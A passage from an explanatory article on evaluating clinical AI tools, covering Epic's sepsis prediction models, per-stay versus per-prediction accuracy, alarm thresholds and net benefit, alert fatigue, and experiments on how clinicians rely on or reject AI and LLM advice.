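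The study design may also have inflated version 2's measured accuracy. Its alarms were live while version 1 ran silently, so a version 2 alarm could prompt the cultures and antibiotics that later counted as evidence of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already relied on the alarms for patient care.

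Many hospitals have not moved to the better model. Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals in total, were using version 2 in August 2025, and that more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

### Counting hospital stays and counting predictions

All the version 2 figures so far treat a whole visit or stay as one prediction, but the software issues a new score every 15 minutes, or 96 a day. Suppose a patient's score crosses the threshold once on Monday morning, drops back, and stays low until she develops sepsis on Wednesday night. A per-stay count records this as a correct prediction. If each score is instead judged by whether she develops sepsis within the next four hours, Monday's alarm was false and all 16 scores in the four hours before onset were misses.

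Wong and colleagues also did the calculation per prediction. They kept the same thresholds and counted an alarm as correct only if sepsis followed within four hours:

| Next four hours | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity | 25% | 42% | 44% | 37% |
| PPV | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Alarms per true alarm | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

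Sensitivity was 60% everywhere when counted per hospital stay. Positive predictive value falls so much mainly because sepsis is rare in any given four-hour window, even among patients who eventually develop it.

Version 1 had the same problem. Staff at Michigan who responded only to a patient's first alarm would have had to evaluate 15 patients to find one with sepsis, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. (The university's own article gives eight.) Staff who reassessed patients at every alarm would have needed 109 evaluations to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next four hours.

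Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, explain why scoring per stay is biased as well as lenient. Their preprint covers 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, where version 2 ran silently without local retraining. For patients who developed sepsis, the per-stay method took the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it took the highest score of the whole stay. Patients without sepsis also tended to have short stays (a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis), which gave the model few chances to raise a false alarm. The AUROC was 0.86 per stay but 0.62 per prediction, looking eight hours ahead, and PPV fell from 14.5% to about 4%.

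That 0.62 is much lower than the per-prediction results at the other four systems. The lack of retraining may be one reason, and the method is probably another. Tuttle and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results, so a model's measured accuracy doesn't rise simply because it gives higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis in their data began.

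Counting each prediction separately can also mislead. With a four-hour window, an alarm five hours before sepsis counts as false, even though a doctor might find it very useful. Dozens of the alarms can be repeat scores for one patient. When Wong and colleagues counted an alarm as correct if sepsis followed at any time during the stay, there were only four to eight alarms for each correct one. That longer window suits a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, while a four-hour window is better for a pop-up that prompts a nurse to act immediately.

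Hospitals often silence repeat alarms for some hours after the first. In a simulation by Wong and colleagues, eight hours of silence cut the number of alarms substantially but left PPV low. When Tuttle and colleagues used the same interval, the per-prediction AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They think early false alarms had silenced later alarms, closer to the time when sepsis began. A hospital should therefore test the model with its silencing rule in place, because the rule affects which warnings reach the staff.

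### One model, three definitions of sepsis

The argument over version 1 left open how much a definition alone can change the results. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, and scored the same 198,494 visits against three definitions:

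| Definition | Main use | Septic visits | AUROC | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 0.11 |

Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model performed best on Sepsis-3, the definition they had trained it on. That holds for the precision–recall curve, but the AUROC was highest for SEP-1. The two measures give different results partly because of the base rate, since Sepsis-3 labels more than twice as many patients septic. A vendor could accurately report any of the three AUROCs.

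The mix of patients affected the results even more than the definition of sepsis did. In 68% of visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and very few of these patients had sepsis. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 across all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital. Much of the model's apparent skill probably came from separating people with minor problems from people who were obviously ill, which triage nurses already do.

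Dutta and colleagues also report that the model did no worse when they used only scores from before clinicians had recognised sepsis. I would not put much weight on this for Sepsis-3. Under that definition, they date the onset of sepsis from the first order for a culture or antibiotics, so excluding scores after those orders removes very little. When they kept only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

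Changing the timing used in the test cannot fix a label that depends on doctors' orders. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study, which also used Sepsis-3, left out any septic patient who never got treatment.

### Checking subgroups

Hospitals also compare a tool's accuracy by age, sex and race. Wong and colleagues did this at all four systems and found no major differences beyond those expected from each group's rate of sepsis. But they compared groups mainly by AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients. A model can rank patients well within a group even when the threshold shared by all groups works poorly for that group.

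In the Boston data, for example, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.87 among patients under 34, about the same as for everyone. But young patients generally got low scores, so the standard threshold of 25 caught only 35% of their sepsis cases, compared with 67% among patients over 69. Nearly a third of the older patients without sepsis set off a false alarm. The gap between the age groups is too large to ignore, although the exact figure for young patients is uncertain because Tuttle and colleagues had only 54 septic patients under 34.

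Small numbers limit most subgroup checks. Mass General Brigham had nearly 200,000 visits, yet only 10 patients in its "multiracial or other" group met the SEP-1 definition. Wrong labels are harder to detect than a small sample. If staff miss sepsis more often in one group, a model that misses the same cases will look accurate.

### What TRIPOD+AI asks researchers to report

Readers can find problems like these only if researchers describe what they did. TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test a prediction model, whether it uses machine learning or older statistical methods. It replaced a 2015 checklist that focused on regression models. Collins and colleagues ask for a complete account of why the study was done, how it was done and what it found. They use "evaluation" to cover ranking, calibration and clinical utility, which is whether using the model would do more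 good than harm. They also want the test data to represent the patients the hospital will use the model on. They updated the checklist partly to address fairness between groups, the sharing of methods and data, and the difficulty of telling which inputs some machine-learning models use.

The Epic studies show why full reporting matters. Wong and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI and reported how many septic patients they had left out at each site, so readers can work out that sensitivity at Michigan might actually be 42%. Epic's own results for version 2 are harder to examine. Wong and colleagues learned of them in a Microsoft Teams meeting with company staff, and give the AUROC as 0.83 to 0.86 across three sites. Dutta and colleagues give Epic's range as 0.84 to 0.88, also across three health systems, and note that the full details are available to Epic's customers. Outsiders cannot find out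 why the two ranges differ.

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of what a study should report, so a study can satisfy every item and still describe a poor model or a weak test. A hospital has to read the results as well as check that the study followed the checklist.

### What changes when the tool is a language model

Developers often promote medical LLMs by citing their scores on exam questions. An exam question sets out the relevant facts in a paragraph and usually offers a short list of answers. A patient's record can have hundreds of entries, many irrelevant and some wrong, and it doesn't come with a list of possible answers. *Understanding Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) adds that an LLM may perform differently at summarising, answering questions and classifying data, so a high exam score is evidence about only one kind of task.

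The test questions may also have been in the model's training data. LLMs are trained on enormous amounts of public text, and *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (2026), a paper on radiology research, questions for this reason whether test data are independent. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and 400 of them were in the training text with their answers. If the model gets 98% of those right and 75% of the rest, its score is 84%. The hospital's patients will all be new to the model, so 75% is the better guide, but researchers can't calculate it unless they know which 400 questions to remove. A hospital that tests the Epic model on next month's patients can at least be sure that the developer didn't train it on them.

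Testing on recent, unpublished patient records avoids most of this problem. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test at Peking University Shenzhen Hospital in which every model diagnosed the same emergency intensive-care patients, admitted between April 2025 and March 2026. Three intensive-care specialists established the correct diagnoses without seeing the models' answers, so the models could not influence the standard used to judge them. As in silent running, the researchers kept the models out of actual care. Such a test takes more work than a sepsis study, because software can count alarms but experts have to judge free-text advice, as the reviewers in the Kenyan clinics did.

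An LLM can also give different answers to identical input, because it picks each word partly at random. If it gives the right advice on a certain case 90% of the time and two nurses enter that case separately, there is an 18% chance (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) that only one of them gets the right advice. A test that runs each case once can estimate average accuracy but can't reveal this inconsistency, so researchers need to run each case several times and report how often the answers agree.

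The prompt, or the instructions given to the model, is also part of the tool, so a hospital that changes its wording is no longer using the tool that researchers tested. Published studies often leave the prompt out. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (2025) checked 23 studies of LLMs in kidney medicine against TRIPOD-LLM, a version of the reporting checklist adapted for language models. Many omitted details of the prompts and the model's setup, so another hospital could not repeat those tests. Few dealt with fairness or the conditions of real use.

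Developers also replace LLMs with new versions, sometimes with different training data or a different design. Dutta and colleagues could keep their sepsis model unchanged throughout the silent test, but a hospital that uses an LLM over the internet may have to accept the provider's updates. The hospital should record the version, prompt and settings it tested and repeat the test whenever one of them changes. Performance may also drift more slowly after launch. With a private set of 300 local cases, the hospital would detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% but could easily miss a fall to 88%.

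## Choosing when the tool should raise an alarm

Local testing shows how accurate a tool is at each alarm threshold, but choosing a threshold also requires judging how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

### The threshold rule

Suppose the software estimates that a patient has a risk *p* of sepsis. If it stays silent, there is a probability *p* that it has missed a case, at a cost of C_FN (FN stands for false negative). If it alerts a nurse, there is a probability 1 − *p* that the alarm is false, at a cost of C_FP (false positive). "Cost" means any kind of harm, including wasted time and unnecessary treatment. An alarm is worthwhile when the expected cost of silence is at least as high as the expected cost of alerting:

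p × C_FN ≥ (1 − p) × C_FP

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

p ≥ C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is four times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%.

Pauker and Kassirer derived this rule in 1975 for doctors who must decide whether to treat without further tests. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues write it as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is how much treatment helps a patient who has the disease and H is how much it harms one who doesn't. The two versions are equivalent because a patient whose disease is missed loses the benefit B.

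Missing a case does little harm if treatment would have made little difference. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the two events are equally bad, only patients with a risk above 10% should take the drug, because at 10% it prevents one heart attack and causes one serious side effect per 100 patients. If the drug were twice as effective, the threshold would fall to 5%. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for the patient's own values, so someone who dreaded the side effect twice as much as a heart attack should take the original drug only if their risk were above 20%.

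### Who sets the costs

Van Calster and colleagues argue that thresholds should be chosen for medical rather than statistical reasons, and that the consequences of errors may vary with the patient, the clinician and the health system. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%. A clinician using the 5% threshold accepts up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer treated, while one using 40% accepts up to three for every two cancers. There is no agreed way to narrow such a range. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that researchers have repeatedly tried to quantify treatment thresholds without agreeing on a method.

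A surgeon can ask a patient what she would prefer, but a sepsis alarm monitors every patient on the ward. Most of them have never heard of it, so the hospital has to decide for them when it should sound. Epic told Jercich that each health system needs to balance missed cases against false alarms "for each type of user".

Some developers avoid deciding how much worse a miss is than a false alarm by picking the threshold that gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Van Calster and colleagues object that this amounts to setting the threshold at the base rate. A miss would then count as 14 times as bad as a false alarm at a base rate of 6.6%, and 99 times as bad at a base rate of 1%, even though the harm each error does to a patient is the same in both cases.

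### Why the risks must be calibrated

The rule compares *p* with a threshold, so *p* has to be close to the patient's real risk. Suppose a hospital sets the threshold at 10% because it is willing to accept nine false alarms per true one. If the model reports 10% for patients who develop sepsis only 5% of the time, the hospital will get 19 false alarms per true one among these patients. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* points out that errors close to the threshold matter most. A patient whose real risk is 80% will still trigger the alarm if the model reports 60%.

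Bad calibration can make a model worse than having no model. If it overestimates risk, the hospital may do better to ignore it and alert no one, according to *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*. If it underestimates risk, checking everyone may be better. Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate cancer model that underestimated risk and did worse than giving a biopsy to every man with a raised blood marker.

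### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit puts true and false alarms on one scale. For *n* patients, with TP true alarms, FP false alarms and a threshold risk *t*:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

The last term is the weight given to a false alarm relative to a true one. At a threshold of 10% it is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one ninth, so nine false alarms cancel out one true alarm. A net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding seven real cases per 100 patients with no false alarms.

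A tool's net benefit means little until it is compared with that of the simplest alternatives, acting on every patient or on none. Acting on none always has a net benefit of zero. In the 894 women whose records Van Calster and colleagues analysed, ADNEX had a net benefit of 0.44 at a threshold of 10%, compared with about 0.43 for giving everyone advanced surgery. Although the difference is small, the model would have spared 296 women with benign tumours from advanced surgery, while missing 20 cancers. If each missed cancer counts as nine unnecessary operations, the misses offset 180 of the 296 operations avoided, leaving a net reduction of 116.

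Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, repeats the calculation over a range of thresholds and plots the results. A model is worth using if its curve is the highest across all the thresholds that reasonable clinicians or patients might choose. Doctors have to decide first which thresholds are reasonable, by comparing the harms, and then check whether the model helps at those thresholds. Vickers and colleagues warn against using the plot to choose the threshold, such as setting it between 30% and 40% because the model does best there.

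### A worked example: the first Epic model

The counts from Wong and colleagues' 2021 test of Epic's first sepsis model, which raised an alarm at a score of 6, are enough to calculate net benefit. Per 1,000 hospital stays, there were about 66 cases of sepsis, of which the model caught 22 and missed 44. It also raised 159 false alarms. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 stays at five threshold risks. "Alert everyone" means that staff check every patient for sepsis, and "alert no one" always has a net benefit of zero.

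| Threshold risk | False alarms that cancel one true alarm | Epic alarm | Alert everyone | Best choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2% | 49 | 18.7 | 47.3 | Alert everyone |
| 5% | 19 | 13.5 | 17.2 | Alert everyone |
| 8% | 11.5 | 8.1 | −14.8 | Epic alarm |
| 10% | 9 | 4.2 | −37.4 | Epic alarm |
| 15% | 5.7 | −6.2 | −98.4 | Alert no one |

The Epic alarm is the best of the three options only if a hospital's risk threshold for sending a nurse is between about 5% and 12%. The upper limit is the alarm's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who had sepsis. A hospital that requires a risk of at least 15% to send a nurse therefore shouldn't send one to the patients the alarm flags. The lower limit is the rate of sepsis among patients the model did not flag, which was 5.4%. A hospital that would check patients at a 2% risk should check those patients too.

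The alarm is useful to a hospital that considers a miss about 7 to 17 times as harmful as a false alarm. This range is narrow, and sensible people could put the ratio outside it. If a false alarm means a two-minute look at the patient, a miss could well be 50 times as harmful. If a false alarm means antibiotics and a night of blood tests for an uninfected patient, the ratio could be below 7.

The range applies only to an alarm set at a score of 6. *Decision curve analysis* explains that a proper decision curve would move the alarm's cut-off along with the threshold risk, because the same threshold determines which patients to flag and how much false alarms count. With a higher cut-off, the model would flag fewer patients, probably with a better PPV, and might be useful to a hospital whose threshold risk is above 12%.

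The calculation also favours the model, because it counts every septic patient flagged as a benefit of the alarm, although clinicians gave most of them timely antibiotics anyway. A stricter calculation assumes that only septic patients without timely antibiotics could benefit from an alarm (183 of those flagged and about 40% of those missed) and counts every other alarm as false. The useful range then shrinks to thresholds between roughly 2.2% and 2.6%, so the alarm is the best choice for hardly any hospital. This assumption is harsh, since an alarm might speed up other parts of a patient's treatment, so the truth probably lies between the two results.

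### Alert fatigue

The threshold rule counts every false alarm as equally harmful, but a nurse's twentieth false alarm of the shift probably does more harm than her first, because it makes her more likely to dismiss the next real one. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes a definition of alert fatigue as a doctor's declining response to a type of alert after repeated exposure to it, and adds that the effect can spread to other types of alert.

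Lowering the alarm threshold can reduce the number of patients who get a response, because staff tire of frequent alerts and act on a smaller share of them. For example, if an alarm catches 60 of every 100 septic patients and staff act on 80% of its alerts, 48 patients get a response. If the hospital lowers the threshold so that the alarm catches 80, but staff then act on only half of its alerts, the number falls to 40.

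Most of the measured rates come from prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, duplicate drugs and dangerous combinations. The same review of allergy checking reports that doctors at two university hospitals overrode 2,280 of 2,455 such alerts (93%). At two large academic centres, it reports, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. The software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs doctors ordered for inpatients.

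*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* found that doctors in one emergency department overrode 64% of 102,887 alerts. They overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill, so they were not dismissing every alert.

Overriding an alert can be the right decision. If nine alerts in ten are irrelevant, a doctor who overrides 90% of them may be right every time. Reviewers in the Saudi study examined a sample of 307 alerts and most often judged overrides inappropriate when the alert concerned a drug allergy, which can cause anything from hives to anaphylactic shock. Such overrides risk harm, but override rates don't measure how many patients were actually hurt. Prescribing alerts may still do a lot of good. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites research that associates decision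 support with up to 81% fewer medication errors in hospitals, but warns that overriding can become a habit that leads clinicians to overlook real dangers.

Sepsis alarms have also frustrated staff. The University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alarms in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* points out that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when a hospital is short of staff, so the pause doesn't prove that the model had become less accurate.

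Designers can also set the threshold to limit alarm fatigue. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department where an earlier screening process had produced so many false alarms that clinicians stopped engaging with it. For the new alarm, the team chose a cut-off of 5% to keep the number of alerts down, and accepted a sensitivity of 76%, below its target of 80%.

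### Remedies and what they give up

The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to remove triggers unrelated to the disease. In a children's intensive care unit in Michigan, routine respiratory treatments set off about 15% of sepsis alerts, according to *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*. Excluding these alerts should cause few missed cases, provided the software can distinguish the effects of a treatment from a real change in the patient's breathing.

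Silencing repeat alarms reduces the number of alarms but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate, as Wong and colleagues found with the second Epic model. It can also suppress a later, correct alarm. In the children's unit, repeat alerts were silenced only if the bedside nurse completed a screening form correctly. Otherwise the alerts kept coming, which penalised nurses who were too busy to fill in the form.

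A tiered system interrupts staff only for the highest risks and shows lower ones less intrusively. This follows from the threshold rule, because some kinds of alert burden staff more than others. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a glance at a watch list, but only nine times as bad as an interruption, patients should join the list at a risk of 2% and trigger a pop-up at 10%. On a busy night, though, nobody may look at the list. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* suggests softening some compulsory alerts and switching off those with little clinical value. Doctors can more easily ignore a softened alert, and switching one off loses any rare cases it would have caught.

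Hospitals can also route alarms to a dedicated team. Epic advises setting a lower threshold for such a team than for ward doctors and nurses. False alarms are less disruptive to a team whose main job is to answer them, and they don't interrupt the ward staff. But the hospital has to pay for the team, and the people who respond first may know little about the patient. If the team is small, a low threshold may shift alarm fatigue from the ward staff to the team.

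### Can a missed case have a price?

Many people would refuse to say how many false alarms a life is worth. There is also a practical objection. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on breast radiotherapy, says that the gains and losses in the net benefit formula are impossible to measure in most applications.

The usual reply is that any threshold already reflects a trade-off between the two harms. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* describes the threshold as implicitly encoding the ratio between them. A hospital that set the first Epic alarm at 6 accepted about seven false alarms for each septic patient it flagged, whether or not anyone had discussed that number. Going without an alarm doesn't avoid the trade-off, because the hospital then accepts whatever cases its staff miss.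 If nurses check everyone instead, they have less time for other patients, some of whom may also be in danger.

This reply is right that a ratio is unavoidable, but it doesn't show that a particular hospital has chosen a good one or had the right to choose for its patients. It also doesn't solve the measurement problem. How much the choice of ratio matters depends on the tool. ADNEX did better than operating on everyone or no one at every threshold from 5% to 40%, so clinicians who disagree about the harm of unnecessary surgery can still agree to use it. With the first Epic model, a hospital that thinks a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm should switch the alarm on, while one that thinks it is 20 times as bad should check every patient instead.

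## How people follow, ignore and misjudge the advice

The net benefit formula counts every true alarm as a patient found, which assumes that the nurse acts on it. But she may dismiss a true alarm or act on a false one. Once a hospital has set its threshold, the tool's value depends on how well its users can tell good advice from bad.

### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, for example by giving antibiotics to an uninfected patient because a sepsis alarm went off. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the tool did not flag it.

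Errors of omission are harder to study because hospitals log the alarms that sounded but do not record when a nurse sees no alarm and moves on. The absence of an alarm may also be little reason to worry less about a patient. At Michigan, sepsis was almost as common among the stays that the first Epic model did not flag (5.4%) as among all stays (6.6%).

The Copenhagen dispatchers who missed cardiac arrests despite an alert showed the opposite failure, under-reliance. Clinicians in the Kenyan clinics also rejected some of the LLM's red alerts. A hospital that tries to prevent one failure can easily cause the other. If it keeps warning staff that the tool makes mistakes, they may reject more of its good advice as well as its bad advice.

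### Why people check some advice and not the rest

Checking takes effort, and people weigh that effort against what they stand to gain. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, reports that people are less likely to accept bad advice when a mistake would have consequences for them. They take more care over an email to their boss than over judging the mood of a tweet. The emergency doctors who overrode fewer prescribing alerts for their sickest patients may have made a similar calculation.

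As a tool improves, people have less reason to check its advice, because each mistake takes longer to find. Suppose a proper check takes five minutes and always reveals a mistake if there is one. If the tool is wrong in one case out of 10, a doctor spends 50 minutes on checks, on average, for each mistake she finds. If it is wrong in one case out of 100, she spends more than eight hours. Most busy people would stop checking long before they had spent that much time, and they would have little practice at it when a mistake did come.

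Raees and Papangelis report that people who lack expertise rely on AI more heavily, especially as the task gets more complex, which is also when they are least able to judge its advice. But expertise doesn't reliably prevent overreliance. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites an experiment in which explanations led people who said they knew the task well into automation bias.

There is less evidence on the effects of working conditions. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for a 2025 trial in which physicians received flawed ChatGPT advice, lists long shifts, low vigilance and diffusion of responsibility (the feeling that someone or something else will answer for the decision) as likely causes of automation bias. These causes are plausible, but the researchers assumed them and the trial did not test them, since it compared good advice with bad rather than tired doctors with rested ones. Time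 pressure could either increase or reduce reliance on advice. A hurried doctor might accept a recommendation without reading the chart, or might never look at the recommendation, like the participants in the trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues, who had often moved on before the advice appeared.

### Two measures of reliance

How often people agree with a tool is a poor measure of how much they rely on it, since a good doctor and a good tool will agree on most patients anyway. In many experiments, researchers instead check whether the final answer was right. They class a wrong answer after wrong advice as over-reliance and a wrong answer after right advice as under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis object that this doesn't show whether the advice had any influence. A doctor who made the same mistake as the AI before she saw its advice would count as over-reliant.

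In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that deal with this problem. The person answers, sees the advice and then answers again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas, which in words are:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person switched from a wrong answer to the right one ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
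- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person kept a right answer ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. A low RAIR means under-reliance on the AI, and a low RSR means that the person gives up correct answers too easily. An alarm that stays silent can also count as advice, since it amounts to a "no".

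Suppose a doctor and an AI each answer the same yes-or-no question about 1,000 patients. The doctor is right 80% of the time on her own and the AI 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the cases divide like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Doctor right at first | 720 | 80 |
| Doctor wrong at first | 180 | 20 |

Assume that the doctor keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it. She then gets the 720 shared successes right and the 20 shared errors wrong, and the advice can only affect the 260 cases where the two disagree:

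final correct answers = 720 + 180 × RAIR + 80 × RSR

With both measures at 0.5, the doctor ends up with 720 + 90 + 40 = 850 correct answers. She has gained 50 from the advice, but the AI alone would have got 900. To do better than the AI, she needs

720 + 180 × RAIR + 80 × RSR > 900

which rearranges to

80 × RSR > 180 × (1 − RAIR)

A doctor working with an AI makes fewer mistakes than the AI alone only if the AI mistakes she avoids by keeping her own answer outnumber the correct recommendations she rejects.

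| How the doctor handles disagreements | RAIR | RSR | Correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always keeps her own answer | 0 | 1 | 800 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 850 |
| Always takes the AI's answer | 1 | 0 | 900 |
| Makes the right choice 70% of the time | 0.7 | 0.7 | 902 |
| Accepts most good advice and rejects half the bad | 0.9 | 0.5 | 922 |
| Always makes the right choice | 1 | 1 | 980 |

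A doctor who scores 0.5 on both measures is choosing no better than a coin toss, although she would still look competent because 85% of her final answers would be right. The AI is right in 180 of the 260 disagreements, or 69%, so even a doctor with some skill at telling good advice from bad can do worse than the AI. If she is equally good at recognizing correct and wrong advice, she has to make the right choice more than 69% of the time to beat it. If she accepts less than about 56% of the correct advice, she can't beat the AI even if she rejects all the wrong advice.

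The condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. If the AI were right 98% of the time, there would be 16 cases where only the doctor was right and 196 where only the AI was. She would have to accept the AI's advice in about 92% of those 196 cases before she could do better than the AI alone.

A doctor can also contribute less when she and the AI make the same mistakes. Suppose that the doctor and the original AI, still 80% and 90% accurate, are both wrong in 60 cases instead of 20, because the same patients are hard for both. The doctor can now correct only 40 of the AI's mistakes, so even if she always knew when to overrule it, she would get only 940 of the 1,000 cases right. Shared mistakes are likely when developers train a model on clinicians' own records, since sepsis that staff overlooked may be recorded as no sepsis. A doctor who can examine the patient has an advantage because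 she may notice something that isn't in the record.

Both measures require people to commit to an answer before they see the advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis review, 20 worked this way at least in part, but many hospital tools show their output alongside the patient's data, so there is no first answer to compare. Asking for a first answer may also change how people treat the advice, which is why some designers use it as a remedy.

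### Experiments with deliberately bad advice

The best-known medical experiment on automation bias, whose main result Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, predates the spread of LLMs in hospitals. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, between April 2022 and January 2023. Participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's illness. They did two cases unaided, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the participants also saw an explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model.

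Unaided accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the change from that baseline:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Some of the biased models should have been easy to spot. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted the bones, where age shows as low density, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

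The heatmaps reduced the damage by 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but it gives hospitals no good reason to rely on heatmaps for catching a biased model. Clinicians who see a bright patch on the collarbone also still have to work out why it might matter.

LLM advice comes in fluent prose, which might make its errors harder or easier to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial that followed the *Trust or Verify?* protocol. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual references. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the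 cases.

Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians named the correct leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Only three of the six recommendations given to the flawed-advice group contained errors, so the loss in those three cases could have been about twice the average. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, and the others presumably could not have been misled by it.

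But the trial had no group without AI, so some of the 14-point difference may be help that the group given flawed advice didn't get, rather than harm from the errors. If unaided physicians would have scored 78%, for example, good advice added about 7 points and flawed advice took away about 5. The trial clearly shows that the quality of the advice affected the physicians' answers, which matters to a hospital choosing a tool, but it can't show whether they would have done better without one.

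Both experiments also used far more bad advice than a decent tool would give. The extra errors make the effect easier to measure, but the direction in which they bias the result is unclear. People who see several errors may become suspicious, while those who have seen 99 good recommendations may accept the hundredth without reading it.

### Good advice that people don't fully use

Under-reliance became a prominent concern after *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to an ordinary LLM did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Yet the LLM alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 74% for physicians using conventional resources such as reference websites.

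One explanation was that physicians didn't know how to question an LLM. Several of the same researchers then built a version of GPT-4 instructed to work alongside a doctor. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested it in 2024 and 2025 on 70 US physicians, who worked through up to six cases in an hour (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*). The doctor and the AI each assessed the case, then the software listed where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. Some physicians gave their assessment before seeing the AI's, and others gave it afterwards.

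Everett and colleagues found that physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's assessment before answering, 82% when they saw it after giving an initial answer, and 75% when they used conventional resources. In the second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after physicians saw the assessment. Physicians also had fewer very low scores with the AI's help, which may matter more for safety than a higher average.

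These results are encouraging, but the trial is weaker evidence of AI's value than its randomised design suggests, because it randomised only the order of work. The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the AI's opinion. No group reviewed the cases a second time without AI, so some of these physicians' improvement could have come from thinking about the patient again.

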